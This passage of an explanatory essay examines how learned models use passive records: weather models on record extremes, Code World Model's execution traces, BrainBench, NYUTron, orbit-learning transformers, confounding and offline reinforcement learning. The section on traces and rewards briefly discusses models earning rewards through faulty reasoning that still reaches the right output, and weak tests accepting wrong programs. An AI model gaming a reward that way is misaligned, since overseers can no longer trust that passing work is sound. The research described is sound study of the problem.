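Most of the learned models the researchers tested, including GraphCast, had smaller errors than HRES across all of 2020's weather. But HRES did better than all of them on record-breaking events at nearly every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the old record. The researchers say this suggests "an implicit cap" on forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

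Testing only on records can mislead, because a forecaster who predicts record heat every day looks excellent if nobody scores the other days. They therefore also tested the models on cases where a record had been forecast, whether or not one occurred, and counted false alarms. HRES still performed better.

Wessel and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the comparison is also unfair because GraphCast was trained on squared error, so it predicts the average outcome. If the best available estimate is a 20% chance of 41°C and an 80% chance of 36°C, it predicts 37°C, which looks 4 degrees too cool on days when the temperature reaches a record 41°C. The other learned models in the study were trained on absolute error, so they predict the median outcome, 36°C, and look even cooler on those days. HRES predicts a single possible outcome, which is sometimes 41°C.

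They point out that HRES also has much smaller errors on records than the average of ENS, although both use the same physics. The test therefore penalizes any forecast of the average, whether or not it comes from a learned model.

Their own study compared whole ensembles on records set in 2022, again measured against 1979 to 2017. They scored the forecast probability of a record with the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if it wasn't).

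| Measure on record heat in 2022 | ENS | ENS with corrections | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement on ENS in Brier score, three days ahead | | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records that occurred for every 100 forecast, three days ahead | 148 | 72 | About 95 | 97 |
| Improvement on ENS at weather stations, three days ahead | | Not reported | 7% | 10% |

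ENS completely missed far more records than the learned models did. The simple correction fixed that but predicted too many records. In July 2022, London, Paris and Brussels all broke their 1979–2017 records. A day and a half before the heat peaked in London, all 50 ENS forecasts were below the temperature that occurred, while GenCast still gave temperatures near it a substantial probability. In Brussels, the learned models at first forecast even higher temperatures than occurred, which a model capped at the local record couldn't have done.

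Which model forecasts records best depends partly on which dataset defines a record. ERA5 has 622,799 records for 2022 and the operational analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts against ERA5, ENS had a better Brier score for records than GenCast and FGN at some lead times, including three days. They consider the operational analysis more reliable because it has a finer grid and uses newer observations, and station measurements support this view.

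Zhang and colleagues expected ensemble models trained on the same archive to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather. Wessel and colleagues' results for heat count against that prediction, but they cover one year and one variable and don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

Forecasting a heat record is also a mild test of extrapolation. A temperature that London has never had is ordinary in Seville, and a model trained on the whole world may learn from Seville what such heat looks like. This could also explain the transfer between ocean basins in Sun and colleagues' experiment, and GraphCast's good forecast of the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which Zhang and colleagues mention. If the archive contains no strong hurricanes anywhere, a model has no similar examples from which to learn what a Category 5 hurricane looks like.

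### Rare storms since then

The newer models predict a real hurricane's path much better than its strength. Chalumeau and colleagues compared the operational GenCast and FGN with ENS on storms from 2025, looking at how much probability each ensemble gave to where the storm actually went. FGN did better than ENS on about 90% of the 41 storms that they could score, and GenCast on 78%. Both models' advantage over ENS was also larger near cyclones than over the world as a whole, but the peak winds they forecast were still too weak.

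*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an earlier Chinese model, predicted typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse than them on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Pangu-Weather was trained to minimize average error and gives a single forecast, so the result may not apply to the newer ensemble models.

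One remedy is to also train models on extreme weather that never happened. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking it from climate simulations, which can produce as many physically plausible extremes as computing power allows. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) altered a real storm. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and they used a weather model to find small changes to the atmosphere that would have sent it on a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the East Coast of the United States in 2012. The altered storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They found similar alternatives for four other hurricanes.

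Training on simulated storms would expose a network to weather that the archive lacks, but no observation would correct the simulation's mistakes about storms that never occurred. The network's forecasts of such storms could therefore be only as good as the simulation.

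## Code execution traces and other records inside language-model training data

A weather archive contains very little that a person decided, but the text that language models train on mixes records with opinions, often in the same sentence. This makes it hard to tell which of the two a model's abilities come from. They are easiest to separate in computer code, because a person writes the program and the computer determines what happens when it runs.

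### A program and its trace

Here is a five-line function in Python, a common programming language:

```python
def f(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(n):
        total = total + i * i
    return total
```

Suppose the programmer meant it to add up the squares of the numbers from 1 to n, and wrote that in a comment. With n set to 3, the answer should be 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. But in Python, `range(3)` produces 0, 1 and 2, so the function returns 5. An execution trace lists the values of the variables after each line runs, which makes the mistake easy to find:

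| Step | Line that runs | `total` | `i` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `total = 0` | 0 | |
| 2 | `for i in range(n)` | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | `total = total + i * i` | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | `for i in range(n)` | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | `total = total + i * i` | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | `for i in range(n)` | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | `total = total + i * i` | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | `for i in range(n)` (no numbers left) | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | `return total` | returns 5 | |

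The comment is behavioral data, and a model that relied on it would predict 14. The trace is an observational record. People designed the rules of Python, but nobody chose the 5, and the programmer didn't expect it.

Unless a program uses something like random numbers or the time of day, the program and its input determine every value in the trace, so the noise floor is zero. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) collected 1.3 million pairs of programs and traces in 14 programming languages, ran each program three times, and removed any whose behavior varied.

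A model that predicted traces perfectly would match the computer at this task but not surpass it, just as a network that copied Stockfish perfectly would only match Stockfish. It would far surpass people, who can't follow a million steps by hand. But an ordinary computer can already run the program, usually with much less computation. It matters more whether learning what programs do makes a model better at other things, such as writing them.

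### Meta's Code World Model

Developers usually train language models on code the same way as on other text, by having the model predict it from left to right. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) argues that a model also has to learn what code does when it runs. The team built Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model, and published its weights. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model trained on Python execution traces at large scale in the middle stage of training.

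To make the traces, the team gathered Python functions from the internet and generated inputs for them, partly by automatic trial and error and partly by prompting Llama 3, an earlier Meta model. Software then ran each function and recorded its variables after every line, producing traces of more than 120 million functions. The team also traced about 33,000 solutions to programming-contest problems and the automated tests of about 70,000 versions of real software projects.

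Llama wrote the contest solutions, and many of them were wrong, but the trace of a wrong program is still a correct record of what that program does.

Code World Model was first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text, about 30% of it code, and then on another 5 trillion tokens. About 30% of those 5 trillion came from code execution traces and from recordings of 3 million sessions in which AI agents tried to fix bugs.

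To find out what each kind of data added, the team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in the last trillion of their 7 trillion training tokens. It tested them on predicting the output of short functions, finding an input that leads to a given output, and fixing real bugs from software projects in SWE-bench Verified.

| Data in the last stage | Outputs predicted | Inputs found | Bugs fixed |
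|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three kinds below | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from the website GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and recordings of agents | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

The traces greatly improved the prediction of outputs but did nothing for fixing bugs. The recordings of agents did help with bugs. In this experiment, each kind of record mainly improved the skill closest to it, which is weaker than the hope that a model would write better software once it knew what code does. (The models were small, and the bug scores came before any reinforcement learning, so a benefit might still appear later.)

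On CruxEval, a test with 800 short Python functions, the full-size model wrote out whole execution traces and got the final output right for 88% of functions. It got about 97% of the intermediate sets of variable values exactly right. When it reasoned in ordinary language instead, it got 94% of the outputs right but wrote more than twice as much text.

Traces can't record every fact about a program. For example, a finite trace can't prove that a program runs forever, because the program might have stopped a moment after the recording ended. The team tested whether Code World Model could tell if a program would stop, using 230 small programs, half of which never do. It judged 94% of them correctly after reasoning, but so did Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training on traces may therefore have added little on this test.

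### Where the predictions go wrong

In tests on CruxEval, Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, found that 73% of Code World Model's wrong answers involved strings (pieces of text), although strings made up only 46% of the outputs.

He then tested the model on chains of simple operations. It got every chain of five operations right for numbers, lists and five other types of data, though he tried only ten examples of each type. For strings, it got 75% right with two operations and 25% with five.

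Rahmani blames the fact that the model receives text as tokens, not letters. The same characters can end up in different tokens depending on what surrounds them. For example, "-." is a single token when it stands alone, but that token doesn't occur in "a-.-.b", so a model that has to split "a-.-.b" at each "-." may fail to find them.

Long programs cause another problem. Rahmani had the model track five variables that kept swapping values. Its accuracy collapsed after 64 swaps, usually because it wrote down the wrong next line of the program, which made everything after that wrong too, and not because it lost track of the values. When he supplied the correct line at every step, the model was still right 90% of the time after 128 swaps.

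These failures have little to do with human ability. People are also bad at tracking 128 swaps, but the model's errors with strings come from how it splits up text. The scores are evidence of how well a particular network learns from traces, not of what the traces contain.

### The same programs with and without traces

A model that improves after training on traces may have done so only because it saw more code. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, tested this possibility with programs in C, a language in which small mistakes can corrupt a computer's memory.

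Some code execution traces come from symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and works out what would happen for every possible value. An ordinary trace covers only one input, so it can miss a bug. For example, one test program keeps subtracting 2 from a number until it reaches 0. A trace that starts at 6 shows no problem, but an odd number skips past 0, wraps around to the largest number the variable can hold, and never reaches 0.

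Bayer and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 3,208 traces in which tracing software had proved that a bug occurs whatever the input. They tested it on 500 other programs, half of which had a bug. When it could reason before answering, the trained model found 67% of the bugs, up from 48% before training. It improved even on kinds of bug that the tracing software doesn't check for. A copy trained on the same programs without the traces did worse than the original model, so the gain came from the traces.

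The choice of traces mattered too. A copy trained on all 34,495 traces, most of which recorded no bug, also did worse than the original. All of these traces record what the software found, but a model seems to learn more about faults from a small set that contains many of them.

However, the trained model's score on programs without a fault fell from 91% to 78%, mainly because it often ran out of space before giving an answer. Its overall accuracy rose by only about 3 percentage points.

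### Traces, test results and experience

Training on a stored trace teaches a model what happened when somebody ran a program. Most strong coding models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own programs and a computer tests them. Code World Model went through it too, on about 81,000 programming problems, 12,600 software bugs and 278,000 math problems. For a programming problem, the reward was 1 if the program passed every test and −1 if it didn't.

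This is experience, because the tests produce a result even for a program that nobody has written before.

Even here, people influence the reward. They decide what the tests check, and a bad set of tests will accept a wrong program. The five-line function above would pass if its only test were n = 0, because the sum the programmer wanted and the sum the function computes are both 0. For software bugs, the CodeGen Team also reduced the penalty for a failed attempt if the change resembled a human programmer's fix, which makes this part of the reward a form of imitation.

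A model's own attempts at a task can also become training data. Early versions of Code World Model could hardly fix any bugs because they kept making formatting errors, so the team saved a model's successful attempts and trained the next version on them. Over three rounds, the share of bugs fixed rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%. The recordings of agents are similar, except that Llama and Qwen models chose the commands. The computer still determined the replies.

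Not all reinforcement learning provides experience in this sense. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, rewarded models for predicting what an existing program would print. The correct output was already recorded, and nothing the models did could change it, so they were still learning from an archive.

In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can earn such rewards by reaching the right output through faulty reasoning. For example, it could give the correct return value of 5 for the function above even though its reasoning has the loop running only twice. They therefore made the model predict intermediate values as well and checked those against the real ones. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.1% on CruxEval.

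Two studies suggest that stored execution traces and reinforcement learning teach models somewhat different things. In *CodeRL+* (2025), reinforcement learning that rewarded a model only for writing correct programs barely improved its ability to predict programs' outputs. Adding training on what happens during execution improved that ability steadily. A model can apparently get better at passing tests without getting much better at following a program step by step.

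Maimon and colleagues trained models on stored execution traces before having them practice predicting program outputs through reinforcement learning. Another model first rewrote the traces in plain English, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that ended with the wrong output. After the same reinforcement learning, a model with 7 billion parameters correctly predicted 79.7% of contest programs' outputs if it had trained on the traces and 75.7% if it hadn't. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the figures were 66.4% and 57.1%.

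Predicting execution also helped Code World Model write programs. One version wrote a solution to a contest problem, predicted what it would print for the sample inputs, and revised it if the prediction looked wrong. It solved 63.2% of one set of problems, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to solve contest problems. When the model could run its code, it solved 65.3%, so predicting execution provided roughly half the benefit of running the code. The model still struggles with calculations such as multiplying large numbers, which a computer does instantly.

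### Predicting the results of neuroscience experiments

Records in ordinary prose are harder to isolate because their writers also choose the words. The clearest test uses results that scientists report in papers.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench. They took 200 summaries of studies published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with the results changed, for example by reversing the direction of an effect or swapping the roles of two brain regions. They left the background and methods as they were. Test-takers had to pick the real version.

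The researchers didn't ask the language models any questions. They measured how predictable each model found the two versions, using a quantity called perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_i$ given all the tokens before it, and $t$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. This method takes the model's forecast directly from its probabilities, which may contain information that would not appear in the text it writes.

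The models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, and every model beat the 63.4% average of the 171 neuroscientists who took part. Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers kept only the 20% of answers to each study that came from the people who rated themselves most expert on its topic, human accuracy rose to 66.2%.

A model could have scored well by remembering the studies, so the researchers ran several checks:

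- They compared how predictable each summary was to a model with how well a general-purpose file-compression program could shrink it. Text that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorized. The Gettysburg Address showed signs of this, but BrainBench didn't.
- They found that models did no better on studies from early 2023 than on later ones, although drafts of the early studies were more likely to have been in the training data.
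- They trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, leaving out drafts and everything in BrainBench. It still beat the human experts.

The compression check is weaker than it looks. For some models, the researchers knew which papers had been in the training data, and the check gave similar results for those papers and for papers that hadn't been. It can detect a speech that appears thousands of times, but apparently not a paper that appears once. The small model is much better evidence because it couldn't have seen the answers.

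The models used the background and methods and weren't just spotting clumsy edits in the changed sentences. When the researchers showed them only the sentences that differed, their accuracy fell sharply. But scientists write the background after they know the result, and they may present the problem in a way that hints at the answer. Choosing between two finished summaries is therefore easier than forecasting the result from a plan for the experiment. The neuroscientists had the same hints, so this doesn't explain why the models did better.

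The models also didn't seem to be copying neuroscientists' intuitions. The questions that were hard for people were mostly different from those that were hard for the models. The average correlation in difficulty between people and models was 0.15, while the correlation between one model and another was 0.75. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did well on BrainBench, so the skill doesn't seem to require reading the way people do.

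The models did worse after developers had trained them further to hold conversations the way people want. Luo and colleagues suspect that this training interferes with scientific prediction. Whatever the cause, some of what the models had learned about results was harder to detect afterward.

BrainBench is good evidence that a model trained on scientists' writing can predict new results better than individual scientists can, but it doesn't prove that the results reported in the papers are the reason. The models were trained on far more papers than any neuroscientist has read, and part of their advantage may come from combining the opinions of thousands of researchers. Scientists also often don't publish experiments that found nothing, so a model trained on papers learns which results get published, and BrainBench tests it on published results.

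### Doctors' notes and what happened to the patients

Luo and colleagues tested models on results that scientists had reported. A hospital can go further and train a model directly on later events, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) did at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. Their model, NYUTron, has 109 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

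NYUTron first trained on 7.25 million notes about 387,144 patients, about 4.1 billion words in all. The researchers hid some words in each note, and the model learned to fill them in. The hidden words included doctors' opinions and test results that doctors had copied into the notes.

The researchers then trained it further on what happened to the patients. For example, they trained it to predict from a doctor's discharge note whether the patient would return to the hospital within 30 days.

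Six doctors and NYUTron each used 20 of these notes to predict which patients would return within 30 days. Eleven of the patients returned. The typical doctor identified about half of them and NYUTron identified 82%, and both wrongly flagged one of the nine who did not return. NYUTron's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 77.8%, and the typical doctor's was 62.8%.

With so few patients, one more correct prediction changes the share identified by nine points, so this comparison is only suggestive. NYUTron's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since finding nine of 11 patients with one false alarm would give an F1 score of 86%. The doctors may also have been at a disadvantage, because they had only a written summary and so knew less than a doctor who had treated the patient.

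In the study, the model did better than a typical doctor but not the best one. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, said the most senior physician had "superhuman performance, better than the model", according to Freethink.

A larger test compared NYUTron with other programs on patients from a later period than its training data. Given one random patient who returned and one who didn't, NYUTron gave the higher risk to the one who returned 79.9% of the time. That was about 5 points better than a model that used the standard checklist, which covers facts such as the length of the stay and recent emergency visits.

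Because NYUTron had already trained on doctors' notes, it needed fewer patients with known outcomes. It reached 75% on this measure with about 10,000, while a network of the same kind with no earlier training needed about 100,000. Networks that had trained on web pages and biomedical text instead of hospital notes did no better than the one with no earlier training.

NYUTron also predicted which patients would die in the hospital, an outcome that doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, and which claims an insurance company would at first refuse to pay, which is a human decision.

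NYUTron is also limited to what the notes contain. If a doctor doesn't write down that a patient lives alone, the model can't use that fact, no matter how many outcomes it trains on.

### Questions that have since been answered

Forecasting websites ask people how likely future events are, such as a parliament passing a law by December. Once the date arrives, the site has both what people predicted and what happened, and a model could be trained to predict either one.

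Suppose people give each of 100 similar events an 80% probability, and 60 of them happen. A model trained to copy the forecasts would also predict 80%, for an average Brier score of 0.28 (lower is better). A model trained on the outcomes would learn to predict 60% and score 0.24, which is the noise floor if nothing distinguishes the 60 events from the other 40.

A developer testing forecasts has to make sure that the model's training text doesn't already contain the answers. A model trained on the news from December can "forecast" the vote in December perfectly. Developers can avoid this by testing on events that haven't happened yet, but then they have to wait for the answers. Training a model to forecast has the same problem, because the text may already contain the answers to the many old questions available, and new questions can't be scored until the events happen.

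In 2026, people disagreed about whether AI forecasters had caught up with the best human ones. Scott Alexander claimed in Astral Codex Ten that AI superforecasters had arrived. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.) He said he would admit he was wrong if AI forecasters didn't far surpass the best human ones within a year or two. Reeves discussed the claim in AGI Friday and put the chance that AI forecasters would soon be wildly superhuman at no more than 15%.

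These are two writers' expectations, not measurements. A forecasting system can also look up what people have predicted and adjust it slightly, so even a system that beat every individual forecaster might get much of its accuracy from their forecasts. To find out how accurate the system is on its own, researchers would have to test it without giving it access to any human forecasts.

### Why the strongest models can't settle the argument

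If a new commercial model diagnosed patients better than doctors do, its score wouldn't show why. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky could credit the test results and outcomes that doctors recorded in its training text. Silver and Sutton could reply that the model also went through reinforcement learning, and that their argument sets no limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. Or the model may have surpassed the doctors by averaging out their mistakes, as the chess models did with weak players.

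Companies rarely publish how much of each kind of data their strongest models trained on, or how much each kind helped. This limited what Bayer and colleagues could conclude when they tested 14 models on finding faults in C programs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found 92% of the faults. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, found 84%, while Qwen3-Coder, which has 24 times as many parameters as GPT-OSS-20B, found 75%. They suspect that training data and objectives matter more than size, but they can't tell from the scores which data made the difference.

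*Internalizing the Future* (2026) gives an unusually detailed breakdown of 200 billion tokens of recorded agent sessions, including 70 billion from sessions that run code, 60 billion from online research and 20 billion from mathematics. But a session that runs code contains a model's reasoning and commands as well as the computer's output, so only some of the 70 billion tokens record what a computer did. The amount of data is also a poor guide to its effect, since Code World Model's traces greatly improved one skill and did not improve another.

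The effect of one kind of data can also depend on the rest of the training or on how people use the model. In the study by Bayer and colleagues, bug traces raised the share of faults found by 7 percentage points when the model answered immediately, but by 19 when it reasoned first. Without the traces, reasoning slightly lowered the score. Because the effect of the traces depended on whether the model reasoned first, no single figure describes how much of the improvement came from them. The same problem applies to commercial models, which combine many more kinds of data and training methods.

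Researchers can separate the effects of training ingredients in small models by changing one at a time, as the CodeGen Team, Maimon and colleagues, and Bayer and colleagues did. But those studies compare models with each other, not with people. BrainBench and the NYUTron study compare models with people, but neither distinguishes between what the model learned from records and what it learned from human judgment.

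A version of BrainBench could test whether a model's advantage over neuroscientists comes from the results recorded in its training papers. Luo and colleagues have already shown that a small model trained only on neuroscience papers can beat the experts, and they suggest changing which papers a model trains on and measuring the effect on its score. Researchers could train the small model twice, once on complete papers and once on papers without any sentence that reports a result, replacing the missing text with more text that reports no results. If the second model only matched the neuroscientists while the first still beat them, the advantage would come from the recorded results. If both beat the neuroscientists by the same margin, it would come from something else in the papers, perhaps the combined opinions of their authors. Removing the results completely would be difficult, because scientists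 repeat them in their introductions and when they cite each other.

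## Limits of learning from passive records

Someone who thinks an agent must learn by acting can accept that records of the world have no human-level cap and still find them inadequate. Silver and Sutton want an agent to plan with a world model that predicts the consequences of its own actions, and to correct that model as it sees what its actions do. The best argument for this view is that a model can predict an archive extremely well and still predict poorly what will happen when somebody does something new.

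### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Kepler's ellipses predicted where the planets would be, but only Newton's law of gravity explained why and applied to other moving objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, as a language model predicts the next word. In solar systems outside its training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

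To find out what the network had learned, the researchers gave it new tasks with few examples. A learner with few examples relies on its assumptions, so its guesses reveal them. In Newton's mechanics, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next, so a network that had learned the mechanics should give similar answers when these quantities are similar. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of these quantities and trained the network a little further on each. Its answers often differed between similar situations, and it often gave similar answers when the situations were very different.

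They also trained it further to predict the force on a planet, then used software that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When a simple program received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

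The comparison favors that program because the force depends on the planet's mass, which the network could hardly infer from the positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the further training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions reveal their masses, and again got a wrong formula.

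Language models that had learned the law from books didn't solve the problem either. The researchers gave three models from 2025 the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other moments were poor. The test was small, and companies have since replaced these models.

Their experiments with the board game Othello were more encouraging. A transformer first trained to predict moves could then learn to identify which color had more pieces on the board with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a copy without the earlier training. Predicting moves had evidently taught the network much, though not everything, about the board.

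Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with random noise to make the network robust to its own errors. Their network predicted orbits better but still didn't use Newton's law. When the network was given 100 past positions, its internal numbers encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only partly.

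The network switched to forces when the researchers let it see only the last two positions. The reason is visible in an approximate formula for the next position:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms on the right describe the planet's motion without gravity, in which it would repeat its last step in a straight line. The last term is the Sun's pull, where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration and $\Delta t$ is the time between observations. With only two positions, the network has to work out the pull, but with 100 it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

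The networks that saw more positions also made better predictions, because Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise than Newton's method. Training on prediction alone therefore favored Kepler's method. Liu and colleagues got networks to use Newton's method by restricting the input to what they already knew his law requires.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that the test used by Vafa and colleagues changes the network by training it further. They instead left a trained network unchanged and fitted only a simple linear formula to its internal numbers. The formula recovered how gravity weakens with distance, with a correlation above 0.90 on systems unlike the training data. After the kind of further training used in the earlier test, the correlation could fall to about 0.05, because the network had discarded speed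 and distance and relied on constants such as mass.

On this evidence, the network may have represented gravity without using it on new tasks. That matters when conditions change. If the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would be moving just fast enough to escape. A model that continues ellipses would predict that the planet keeps circling. It could still have passed every test on recorded orbits, because the records include no such change.

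### What would have happened without the drug

Records show what happened after people's choices, but not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severely ill. Doctors mostly give a certain drug to the severely ill.

| Patients | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
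| Severely ill | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 330 (33%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate among both severely ill and less ill patients, but patients who received it died almost twice as often as those who didn't, because most of them were already severely ill. Statisticians call this confounding. A model given only whether a patient got the drug will predict a 33% risk of death for those who did and 18% for those who didn't. These are the best possible forecasts from that input, as long as doctors keep prescribing as before. If the hospital treated these forecasts as advice and stopped using the drug, deaths in a similar group would rise from 510 to 600.

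The number the hospital needs is the death rate if somebody gave the drug to everyone, however ill. The usual notation for stepping in like this is $do$. If $a$ is the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $s$ the severity, the two quantities are

$$P(y \mid a) = \sum_s P(y \mid a, s)\,P(s \mid a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(y \mid a, s)\,P(s)$$

The two differ only in how they weight severity. The first uses the mix of patients who happened to get the treatment, and the second uses the mix in the whole population. With the drug, the second gives a death rate of 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%, compared with 30% without it, so the drug would save 7.5 lives per 100 patients.

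This calculation is correct only under some assumptions. The records have to include severity and anything else that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patients' survival. They also have to include some treated and some untreated patients at every level of severity. If doctors had given the drug to all the severely ill, the 50% in the table would be missing, and any number in its place would be a guess. The drug also has to work the same way when the hospital gives it to everyone as it did for the patients in the records.

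If nobody recorded severity, more data of the same kind can't help. There could be a second hospital where severity doesn't affect survival and the drug does raise the death rate from 18% to 33%. Without the severity column, its records would look the same as the first hospital's, even with a billion patients. Neither a model nor a doctor could tell from the records alone which hospital should stop using the drug.

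An experiment can tell them apart. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, the treated and untreated groups will contain about the same number of severely ill patients, whether or not anyone measures severity. In the first hospital, about 225 of 1,000 treated patients and 300 of 1,000 untreated patients would die. Records occasionally contain something close to a coin flip, such as the assignment of judges to defendants in the New York bail study. Assigning patients to whichever doctor is on duty could also work, provided that the doctors differ in how readily they prescribe the drug but otherwise give the same care.

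### Turning predictions into decisions

A forecast is enough for a decision when the decision doesn't affect what the model forecasts. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know the chance of rain. An agent that wants to change something needs a model that also takes an action as input. Planning with such a model usually works like this. The agent proposes many sequences of actions and uses the model to predict where each would lead. It adds up the predicted rewards and picks the sequence with the highest total:

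$$(a_1^*, \dots, a_k^*) = \arg\max_{a_1, \dots, a_k} \sum_{t=1}^{k} \hat r(\hat s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\hat s_t$ is the predicted situation at step $t$, $\hat f$ is the learned model and $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. The agent often takes only the first planned action, observes what happens and plans again.

AlphaGo Zero's search followed the exact rules of Go, so it never considered an impossible position. A learned model makes mistakes, and a search for the highest prediction tends to pick options whose predictions are too high. For example, a factory might use a model to predict a material's strength from its recipe. The usual recipe gives a strength of 50, and the model predicts this almost exactly because it was trained on thousands of records of it. Another 99 recipes, which hardly anyone has tried, would all give a strength of 40, but the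 model's predictions for them are off by about 10 in either direction. On average, the highest of those 99 predictions will be about 65, so the search recommends that recipe and the factory gets a strength of 40 instead of 50.

Testing the model on more of the factory's records would barely reveal the problem, since nearly all of them use the usual recipe. Searching through more untried recipes makes the problem worse. With 10,000 of them, the highest prediction would be over 78, but the actual strength would still be 40.

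One remedy is pessimism, such as subtracting three times the model's typical error from each prediction. The prediction for the best untried recipe would then fall to about 35, and the factory would keep its usual recipe. But it would probably also reject a new recipe with a true strength of 60. The other remedy is to test the recipes. About 16 of the 99 would have predictions above 50, so after about 16 tests the factory would know that none of them was better than the usual one. If one of the 99 did have a strength of 60, it would probably be among those tested. This is a good argument for acting, because experience corrects the model where its mistakes would affect the next decision.

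### Learning from recorded actions and their results

Offline reinforcement learning is a way of learning to choose good actions from existing records, without running new tests. Each record contains a situation, the action somebody took, the reward and the situation that followed. What followed depended on how the world works, even though a person chose the action.

Suppose one driver gets from home to a bridge in 10 minutes and then takes an hour to reach the office. Another takes 40 minutes to reach the bridge and then 10 to reach the office. A model that copied the drivers would choose between their routes at random. Offline reinforcement learning can combine the first driver's route to the bridge with the second driver's route from there to the office, making a 20-minute trip, compared with 50 minutes for the faster driver.

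It does this by estimating a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Leaving out a factor that makes later rewards count slightly less, it repeats the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) - b(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the average recorded reward and $P$ is how often each situation $s'$ followed. The penalty $b$ is large for actions that the records rarely contain, which is the same pessimism as in the factory. It needs to be there because the maximum would otherwise pick out overestimates.

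Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared this approach with behavioral cloning, which is plain copying. They proved worst-case limits on how far each falls short of the best possible behavior. Without constants and slowly growing factors, the limits are

$$\text{copying: } (C^* - 1)H + \frac{|S|H}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{offline: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

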